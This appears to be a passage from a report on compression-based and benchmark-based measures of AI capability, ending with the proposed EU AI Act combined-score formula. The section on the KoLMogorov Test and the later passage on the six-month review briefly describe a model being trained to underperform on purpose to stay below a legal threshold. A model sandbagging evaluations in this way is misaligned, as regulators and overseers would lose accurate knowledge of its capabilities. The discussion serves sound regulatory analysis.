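Counting bits can show progress on tasks where a system almost always fails. If a new tool raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10, the benchmark score would probably still be zero, but the code length would fall from 100 bits to 10.

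However, bits are not always more informative than a success rate. In the experiment with the automatic checker, the system found an acceptable protein 68% of the time without feedback and 98% with it. A success counts for only 6 bits and a failure for roughly 1,200, so nearly all of the 403 bits come from failures. The fall from 403 to 28 bits therefore mostly reflects the change in the success rate.

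The score also depends on how much computation the sender may use. In another experiment, the sender looked for a short summary from which a model could regenerate a children's story. This took an average of 292 bits when the sender tried one summary and 128 bits when it tried 64. A stricter standard for an acceptable story also increased the number of bits. Qin and Zhang conclude that a system's ability to compress is a curve that depends on computation and cannot be described by a single number.

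The researchers tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they warn against applying the numbers to deployed systems. Seed coding also works only if the receiver can replay every step exactly, including tool responses, and a live website may change between runs. In the question experiment, the researchers supplied the relevant documents themselves, so the saving shows how useful the documents were but not whether a system could have found them.

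To use this method, a regulator would have to choose the tasks, tools, computing budget and standard for success, just as it would for a benchmark. Ordinary BPC avoids most of these choices because a tester can compute it on any fresh text, but it does not measure the abilities that an agent adds.

### Getting the probabilities

Anyone can compute BPC for a model whose parameters are public, but many commercial interfaces return only the text of an answer, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A short list may leave out the tokens that affect the score most. If the listed tokens have a combined probability of 95% and the actual next token is not among them, its probability is at most 5%. It therefore adds at least 4.3 bits to the total, but it could add 10 or 20, and the tester can't tell how many.

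The tester also needs to know how the interface calculates its probabilities. A setting called temperature makes a model's predictions more or less concentrated without changing which token is most likely. In the *Information Capacity* tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 increased the number of bits Qwen3-8B-Base needed by 10%, making its score worse than that of the model half its size at temperature 1.

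Base models can be even harder to obtain. OpenAI released the parameters of its gpt-oss models, and Microsoft released those of Phi-4, but neither released the base versions, so *Information Capacity* could not score these models accurately. To apply a BPC rule to such models, a regulator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. It would also have to check that the base model a developer hands over is the one used to build the product on sale.

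## Tests and definitions of intelligence based on description length

A compression score depends on which text the regulator chooses, and Qin and Zhang's method for agents also depends on the choice of tasks and tools. Some researchers have tried to avoid such choices by defining intelligence mathematically, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure how complex a problem is. A computer can then generate as many problems as a tester needs. This would give a regulator a principled unit, the bit, and tests that no model has seen before, but a high score may not mean that a model can do anything useful or dangerous.

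### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros can be produced by the Python program `print("0"*10**12)`, which is 17 characters, or 136 bits, long. A string of a trillion coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has a K of about a trillion bits unless the tosses happen to follow a pattern. Without a pattern, a program can do little better than contain the whole string and print it.

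Most strings, like the coin tosses, cannot be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than those strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be compressed by more than 10 bits.

No procedure can compute K for every string. To prove that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell which. A tester can only find an upper limit, because K is at most the length of any program that prints the string. The digits of pi, for example, look as irregular as coin tosses, but a short program generates them. A tester who failed to find that program would greatly overestimate K.

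K also depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose a 1,000-bit translator lets language B run programs written in language A. Any string then needs at most 1,000 bits more in B than in A, because a programmer can put the translator in front of the A program. The extra 1,000 bits hardly matter for a string of a trillion bits, but for a 20-letter test question they could be much larger than the complexity the tester is trying to measure.

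### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and this total may not exceed 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. The weight 2^(−K) halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest description, so simple environments count for most of the score.

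Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

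The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A very simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the best expected reward. Since K is uncomputable, nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly.

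The choice of reference machine matters more here than for K alone, because a difference of c bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c. The table shows an invented case with three environments, where the second language has a built-in command for chess.

| Environment | K in an ordinary language | K with chess built in | Chess computer's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
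| Guessing game | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 8 bits | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

In the ordinary language, the simple learner scores 0.075 and the chess computer about 0.000001. In a language with chess built in, the same chess computer scores 0.25 and the same learner about 0.009, which reverses their ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking can change, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of language can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum, or bring any computable agent's score close to the maximum. One of their constructions gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward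 once the agent departs from it. They call the resulting measure of intelligence "entirely subjective".

The proof means that mathematics alone can't justify any choice of language, even though no regulator would pick one this contrived. The regulator would have to defend its choice on practical grounds, much as it would have to defend the weights in a BPC average.

Universal intelligence also gives little weight to knowledge of the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI would be a worse driver than Google's self-driving system, which starts with a lot of information about roads. Much of the danger that concerns legislators also depends on specific knowledge, such as how pathogens spread or where software is vulnerable. An agent could have a lot of this knowledge but only a modest universal intelligence score.

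### Letter sequences and random environments

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, resembles part of an ordinary IQ test. A person or machine sees a sequence of letters and supplies the missing one. In the examples that Legg and Hutter reproduce, "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" alternates between letters running backwards from a and letters moving forwards two at a time, so it continues with g and has a higher complexity of 12.

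The test replaces K with Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. This makes the complexity computable, because programs that run for ever no longer block the search. The designers use only sequences whose simplest explanation is much simpler than any other, so each question has one clear answer and the choice of language matters less. The calculation still takes a lot of computing. Legg and Veness (2011) report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the C-test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

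Legg and Hutter report that the C-test gave "intuitively reasonable results" for people, which is weak support for using it on machines. They warn that a computer could do well on standard IQ questions with a collection of special-purpose algorithms and be almost useless at anything else, and the same could happen with letter sequences. A legal threshold based on the C-test might therefore cover a small pattern-finding program that poses no risk. The test also leaves out exploration and planning, because the test-taker's answers don't affect later questions.

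Legg and Veness tried to estimate universal intelligence with a score they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their software writes random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and treats each program as an environment. In every round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over all the programs. The software doesn't need to calculate K or apply weights, because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it. It discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removes the ones that never stop.

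Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the scores came out in the order they expected:

1. An agent that acts at random, which scores zero by design.
2. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action.
3. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, with the more sophisticated versions scoring higher.
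4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

MC-AIXI learns slowly, and it lost its lead when the trials were shorter. A law that used AIQ would therefore have to specify the length of the trials. Small changes to the BF language, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, had little effect on the results, but Legg and Veness tried no other language.

The only evidence that AIQ measures intelligence is that it ranked a few simple learning programs as Legg and Veness expected. But they also report that in a study by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program on a related test. Legg and Veness suspect that the test's environments, which had random patterns, suited algorithms better than people. AIQ's random BF programs may have the same problem, since many of those with about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

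Text compression produces a similarly odd comparison with people. Legg and Hutter put human performance at about 1 bit per character of English. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-70b needed only 0.527 bits per character on web pages. The texts were different, but few people would conclude that this 2023 model was more capable than a person.

Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and simple physics, so that likely environments would resemble real ones. A regulator could also build in computer networks or laboratories. But someone would then have to decide what the simulated world contains and how often each kind of problem occurs, so the test would be open to the same disputes as an ordinary benchmark.

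### Compressing data by writing programs

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model is given a sequence of numbers and has to write the shortest Python program that outputs it. One example in the paper is a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which takes 592 bits to list in full. It includes a run from 110 to 173 in steps of three. Listing those 22 numbers takes 176 bits, but one instruction in a simple language the researchers designed describes them in 24 bits. With similar instructions for the other patterns, the whole sequence takes 320 bits.

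The real data come from speech recordings, Wikipedia and human DNA, mostly in pieces of 128 bytes. The test also uses artificial sequences, generated by running random programs in its own simple language. The two reported measures are how often a model's program prints exactly the right sequence, and how long the correct programs are compared with the same data compressed by gzip. A length ratio below 1 means the model's programs are shorter than gzip's output.

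| Data | Llama 3.1 405B, correct | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, length compared with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 69.5% | 1.34 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 36.4% | 1.43 |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6% | 83.8% | 1.33 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 1.73 |
| Wikipedia text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 1.94 |
| Artificial sequences | 33.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 |

GPT-4o's correct programs were longer than gzip's output on every kind of data. In a sample of correct programs for the real data, more than 95% just repeated the input, so the percentages for real data mostly measure how reliably a model can copy 128 numbers. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-4o overall. All these models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

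Yoran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million artificial sequences and the programs that produced them. The model then solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs a little over half the length of gzip's output, but on the real data it solved at most 0.1%. If a law used the artificial sequences to measure capability, this narrow model would rank far above GPT-4o.

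The test has some advantages for a regulator. Fresh data are unlimited, and a tester can make the items harder by using longer sequences. On 8-bit speech, Llama 3.1 405B's success rate fell from 47.1% at 16 bytes to 14.2% at 128 bytes. The score is also easy to verify, since a computer can run the program and count its bits. Yoran and colleagues' claim that the compression score "cannot be gamed" holds only for attempts to raise it. A developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold could train the model to write longer programs or to get one number wrong.

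There is also little evidence that the score tracks general capability. Larger Llama models usually did better than smaller ones, but on Wikipedia text the 70-billion-parameter model got 9.6% right and the 405-billion-parameter model got 6.5%. A good result would show skill at finding patterns and writing exact code, which might matter for some cyber risks. It would show much less about a model's knowledge of biology or its ability to carry out a long project.

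### Solving puzzles by shortening their description

Searching for short descriptions can produce some problem-solving ability even without pre-training. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a system for solving the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

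CompressARC treats the puzzle as data to compress, with the answer grid left blank. It starts afresh on each puzzle with a network of 76,000 parameters and repeats these steps 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes:

1. The network turns a set of random numbers into a probability for each colour in every cell, including the cells of the missing answer.
2. The software estimates how many bits it would need to specify the random numbers and to correct the network's predictions for the known cells.
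3. It adjusts the network and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce the total.

The answer cells add nothing to the total, so the software gets no feedback on whether they are right. But a rule that describes all the known cells takes fewer bits than storing each one separately. If the network finds the right rule, that rule also fills in the answer.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles with two guesses at each. A more standard network that also trained only on the puzzle it was solving managed 0.75%. Compression may not explain all of the difference, because Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's network specifically for these puzzles. For example, it treats a puzzle the same way when the grids are rotated or the colours are swapped. They also used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve the design. A brute-force search through possible rules, with no neural network,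 had solved 40% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5% on another set in 2024.

A regulator couldn't use CompressARC's bit counts to compare models, because the counts describe a puzzle and depend on the design of one small network. The result is more useful as a warning about puzzle benchmarks, since CompressARC can solve a fifth of ARC-AGI-1, a well-known reasoning test, with no pre-training and very few parameters, yet it can't write a sentence. A law that attached duties to a score of 15% on that test would have covered it.

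### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure called intelligence density:

I = log₂ N ÷ C

C is the number of bits needed to describe the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. A logic gate with two possible outputs and a description of about 4 bits has a density of 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

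The measure distinguishes memorising from generalising. Suppose one system stores all 10,000 products of two-digit numbers in a table, at about 7 bits each, while another stores the rules of long multiplication in 800 bits. Both can give 10,000 outputs, so each system's density is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, divided by its length in bits. That is about 0.0002 for the table (13.3 ÷ 70,000) and about 0.017 for the rules (13.3 ÷ 800). (Choi gives 0.00005 for the table, which doesn't match the formula.) For longer numbers, the table must be far larger, but the rules stay the same length. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density keeps rising without limit as the problems get bigger.

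Density would be a bad basis for a legal threshold because it penalises size. Choi accepts that language models have low density, since they need a very long description to cover many subjects. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each has a C of 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it would need about 2^(4 × 10^12) independent outputs to match the logic gate. The two-part code had a similar flaw, since it ranked a tiny model above Chinchilla. Storing each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32 would also double a model's density, even if its answers stayed the same.

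Choi argues that how density grows matters more than its value at any one size. But by that standard, the rules of addition, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all count as knowing their subjects, so a regulator could not use it to decide which of two language models is more capable. The regulator also could not count N exactly, because Choi defines independence in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Choi suggests that a questioner can approximate the ideal by trying to predict one answer from another, but the result would then depend on the questioner's skill.

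## One capability score from several benchmarks: the method proposed for the EU AI Act

A regulator who cares about useful or dangerous skills learns little from scores on computer-generated puzzles. The regulator could instead combine several ordinary benchmarks into one score. A model may do unusually well on one benchmark, perhaps because it saw the questions in training, but it is less likely to do so on many. Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act names benchmarks as a way to establish high-impact capabilities. In 2025, three researchers proposed a formula for doing so, based on a statistical method that another group had used to study scaling.

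### Observational scaling laws

Researchers usually find a scaling law by training several models of different sizes in the same way and fitting a line to the results. This is expensive, and the line holds only for that way of training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 base models that other people had already trained. They collected the models' scores on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual skill. The models came from 21 families, which are sets of models that share a design but differ in size, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

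Ruan and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of scores varies. The first principal component, or PC1, is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among models. How much it captures depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If there are k benchmarks with equal spread, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, PC1 weights them all equally and its share of the variation is

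share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The share is 90% for two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, and 50% for two unrelated benchmarks. That 50% is no more than either unrelated benchmark captures alone.

Ruan and colleagues found that PC1 captured nearly 80% of the variation in their data and gave weight to all eight benchmarks, so they interpret it as general capability. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, the third emphasised mainly programming, and the three together captured about 97% of the variation. Earlier studies found similar patterns. In one, a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and in another, three factors explained 82% of the variation on a third leaderboard.

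PC1 is also related to training compute. Within a family,

PC1 ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

where θ and ν are constants for that family. The line explained more than 90% of the variation in PC1 within each family whose models had comparable training. The constants differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Microsoft's Phi models did far better than their compute suggested, probably because the count left out the computation used to generate their training data.

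Ruan and colleagues also use the relation in reverse, to convert a model's capability into the FLOP that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. Suppose a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 1, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 2. A new model that scores 2 is then equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23.5, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, however much compute its developer used. This form of effective compute needs no agreed yearly rate of improvement, and lawmakers could in principle use it to set a threshold. But Epoch AI puts the largest Llama 2 model at 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would require extrapolating the relation to about twelve times that much compute.

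Ruan and colleagues tested whether their components predict other abilities. They fitted curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. On four tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models, because prediction would otherwise have been too easy. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions matched the new results well. The components also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks for agents, though the test set was only the top tenth of models on each benchmark.

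This is good evidence that a combined score can measure more than performance on the benchmarks in it. But Ruan and colleagues mostly used simple prompts and left methods that use more computation at run time to future work. They also assumed that benchmark questions had not leaked into the training data. The models they studied predate large-scale reasoning training, so the results can't show whether one component describes reasoning models equally well.

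### The formula

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, organised a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to advise on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In October 2025 it announced six studies by these experts, including *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The editors present this study as its authors' opinion, and it is not the Commission's position. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

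Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six benchmarks but use only four in their worked example:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question.
- GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science.
- MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set.
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test agents on software and machine-learning engineering. They cost more to run, so the study recommends using a subset of each. Without them, the example does not test what a model can do with tools over many steps.

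The researchers ran the four benchmarks on 33 models and turned the results into a formula as follows.

1. For each benchmark, they calculated the average score and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
2. They standardised every score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
3. They found PC1 of the standardised table.
4. They rewrote the result so that anyone can apply it to a new model's ordinary scores.
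5. They chose a reference model and set the legal line at its score.

The result is

score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

where M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, L on MATH Level 5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a fraction of 1.

The study takes GPT-4o as its reference model, a choice it calls arbitrary. GPT-4o's score is

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

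The study reports 0.99 because it uses unrounded weights. The table gives its results for six of the models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
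| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

A model with average results on every benchmark scores 0. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because its scores vary the least, so one point is a larger share of the typical gap between models. Once scores are standardised, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each.

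Because the weights are nearly equal, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, such as an ordinary average of the four scores. On their data, the average and the formula place the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. The choice of reference model matters much more. Six of the 33 models would qualify with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, and only two with o1-preview. According to the study, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o by July 2025.

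The scale also has a maximum of 4.90, which a model gets with perfect scores on all four benchmarks (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25). The best of the 33 models, o3-mini, already had 3.11. That is 1.79 below the maximum and 2.11 above the score of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than nine months earlier.

### What one score leaves out

PC1 explains 69% of the variation in this study, and the next two components explain 18% and 6%. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, PC1 would still explain 25%. If every pair had the same correlation, a share of 69% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59. The benchmarks therefore agree substantially, but a regulator who keeps only PC1 loses nearly a third of the variation among models.

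A weighted sum also lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another. GPT-4o does much better than Qwen2.5-72B on HumanEval and much worse on MATH Level 5, yet their combined scores are close. This may be acceptable if the law is meant to cover capability in general, but it is less suitable if the law is meant to address one kind of harm. According to the study, coding benchmarks would not help to assess capabilities in biology.

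Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of this kind found between one and three main factors, depending on the models and benchmarks. They add that both the models and the benchmarks keep changing. A component that measured general capability in the models of early 2025 may measure something slightly different in later models.

### Two models on opposite sides of both lines

A threshold based on this score would cover different models from the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B show the difference most clearly.

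| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Above the EU's 10^25? | Yes | No |
| Combined score | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| At or above GPT-4o's 0.99? | No | Yes |

The token counts come from the developers. Meta reports 15.6 trillion in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), along with the same compute figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Alibaba reports 18 trillion for pre-training in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B leaves out post-training and the compute that older Qwen models used to generate some of the training data. Both count toward the EU's threshold, and together they would have to equal 29% of the pre-training compute to put the model over it.

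The gap in capability is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured 35.9% for Llama on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 51%. Using 51% raises Llama's combined score from 0.52 to 1.02, just above the threshold. But Epoch AI also got better results for GPT-4o. If Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 results replace the study's for both models, Llama scores 1.13 and GPT-4o scores 1.24. Llama is then below the reference model again, but by 0.11 instead of 0.47.

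Qwen's advantage over Llama shrinks too. In Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Llama is about two points ahead on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HumanEval, while Qwen is nine points ahead on MATH. The report uses the full MATH set, which includes easier problems, and may use a different GPQA set from the study's. With the report's scores in the formula, Qwen leads by only 0.04, compared with 0.59 in the study.

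The two models therefore seem about equally capable, although Llama used roughly five times as much compute. This still counts against the compute threshold, which covers Llama and exempts the other model. But the capability threshold does the reverse, largely because of one low test result.

Other models show an even larger mismatch between compute and benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 43% with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, sixteen times as much.

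### Stable rankings and borderline models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking changes when the data change. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so each value of tau can be converted into a number of swapped pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap |
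|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points in every score | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

(The study also gives 0.72 for the largest noise, apparently left over from an earlier draft.) Removing models had even less effect. Tau averaged 0.98 after the researchers removed 20 of the 33 models at random, and 0.81 when only three remained. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but describe the tests as preliminary.

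These results are reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but a law has to place each model on one side of a line. Mistral Large is just 0.051 below GPT-4o, which is equivalent to 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (0.051 ÷ 3.27 = 0.016). The benchmark has 198 questions, so about three more correct answers would have put Mistral Large over the line.

Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. Epoch AI gives a standard error of about 2 to 3 points for its own GPQA scores, close to the smallest amount of noise in the table. If all four benchmark scores are off by 2.5 points in a typical case, independently of each other, the typical error in the combined score is

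√(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) × 0.025 = 0.13

This is more than twice the gap between the two models. Noise of that size would lift Mistral Large over a threshold fixed at 0.99 about one time in three. Kendall's tau stays at 0.97 because most pairs of models are much further apart and keep their order.

The choice of benchmarks matters in the same way. Removing HumanEval changes the overall ranking less than removing any other benchmark. But GPT-4o is relatively good at HumanEval, and when that benchmark is removed, Mistral Large scores higher than GPT-4o, both with the study's remaining weights and with a plain average. Without MATH Level 5, Qwen2.5-72B falls below GPT-4o. In each comparison, either company would have grounds to dispute the choice of benchmarks, as with the weights in a BPC average.

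### When the test fails

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored −2.66, the third-lowest result of the 33. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, scored 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The researchers call the example a proof of concept with "many known failures" and warn that there may be others they have not identified.

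Several other rows look wrong. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, solved 80.5% of the HumanEval tasks but scored under 3% on each of the other benchmarks. The smallest Llama 2 model has 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly above o1-preview, while the 13-billion-parameter version has zero on three benchmarks. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3% on GPQA Diamond, the average of the whole column. The researchers say software filled in a small number of missing scores, and these two GPQA scores are probably among them.

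A failure like R1's is more troubling for a regulator than random noise because it lowers the scores of models that write long chains of reasoning, which are often the most capable. An official procedure that copied a token limit suited to the models of 2024 could exempt the reasoning models of 2025. A regulator could catch the worst cases by checking for scores below chance, or for a new model that does much worse than its predecessor. A smaller loss, such as the one that may have affected Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond, would be harder to notice.

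The study proposes detailed instructions to reduce such differences. For the four question benchmarks, the model would reason step by step without worked examples. Testers would average three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, which they would run only once. For the agent benchmarks, the model would have at least a command line, Python and a tool for editing files. The regulator could also publish the software that runs the tests. These measures would have helped with R1 only if the instructions also allowed enough tokens for an answer.

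### Tiers and six-month updates

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so the study suggests testing in tiers. The percentages are illustrative.

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is exempt.
2. The remaining models take GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%.
3. Models that are still in scope take the remaining benchmarks, and the developer calculates the combined score.

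In the study's data, 14 of the 33 models pass the first step. If a model must reach both minimum scores in the second step, 11 remain. These 11 include all nine models at or above GPT-4o, so the steps would have saved a lot of testing without missing any of the nine.

They could still miss an uneven model. Suppose a model gets perfect scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, 80% on HumanEval and 40% on MATH Level 5. Its combined score is 3.12, higher than o3-mini's, but it would be exempt at the second step if a model must meet both minimums to stay in scope. The study's wording could also mean that a model is exempt only if it misses both, which would keep this one in scope. A legal text would have to specify which rule applies, because a regulator might worry about a model with expert knowledge of science but weak mathematics.

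Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the test instructions and the threshold every six months, possibly with help from an expert group. They want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general and public, and that take less than roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's work. They also suggest hidden test sets, partly because developers may train on public questions, and list measures against deliberate underperformance.

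As the most advanced models improve, the threshold would rise and some older models would lose their high-impact status. This fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. The changes would make planning harder for developers, because if a model takes a year to train and test, the threshold might move twice before its release.

### The benchmarks since the study

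The proposal treats a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one point of its natural ceiling. In February 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might be saturated and that MMLU-Pro might be close, but judged that GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 were not. The best scores listed in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* are now 97% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on MATH Level 5. Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked third among the models Epoch AI tracks when it came out in July 2024, scores only 51% and 50% on the same two benchmarks.

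Neither benchmark strictly meets the proposal's definition of saturation, because even the best score is two or three points short of 100%. But the answer key may be wrong for some of the remaining questions, and under the proposal, the regulator could lower the ceiling for that reason. Epoch AI still uses both benchmarks in its own capability index (*Included benchmarks*), where they can at least separate weaker models.

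A model with the best listed scores on these two benchmarks and perfect scores on the other two would get 4.76, only 0.14 below the maximum. That gap is about the size of the error from 2.5 points of noise. The formula could still identify models more capable than GPT-4o, but it could not show which of today's leading models are the most advanced.

SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to add a test of agents, marks some correct solutions as wrong. It consists of 500 software problems, and each solution is checked by running tests on the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved all 500 correctly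 could therefore lose about 16 points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 but still includes it in its index.

A regulator using the proposal would already have had to replace many of the benchmarks. Each replacement changes the averages, the weights and the scale, so GPT-4o's 0.99 would no longer apply. The regulator would have to run the new benchmarks on GPT-4o, or choose another reference model, and then test enough other models to fit the formula again. Some old models may no longer be available, and many would score close to zero on benchmarks hard enough to separate the newest models.

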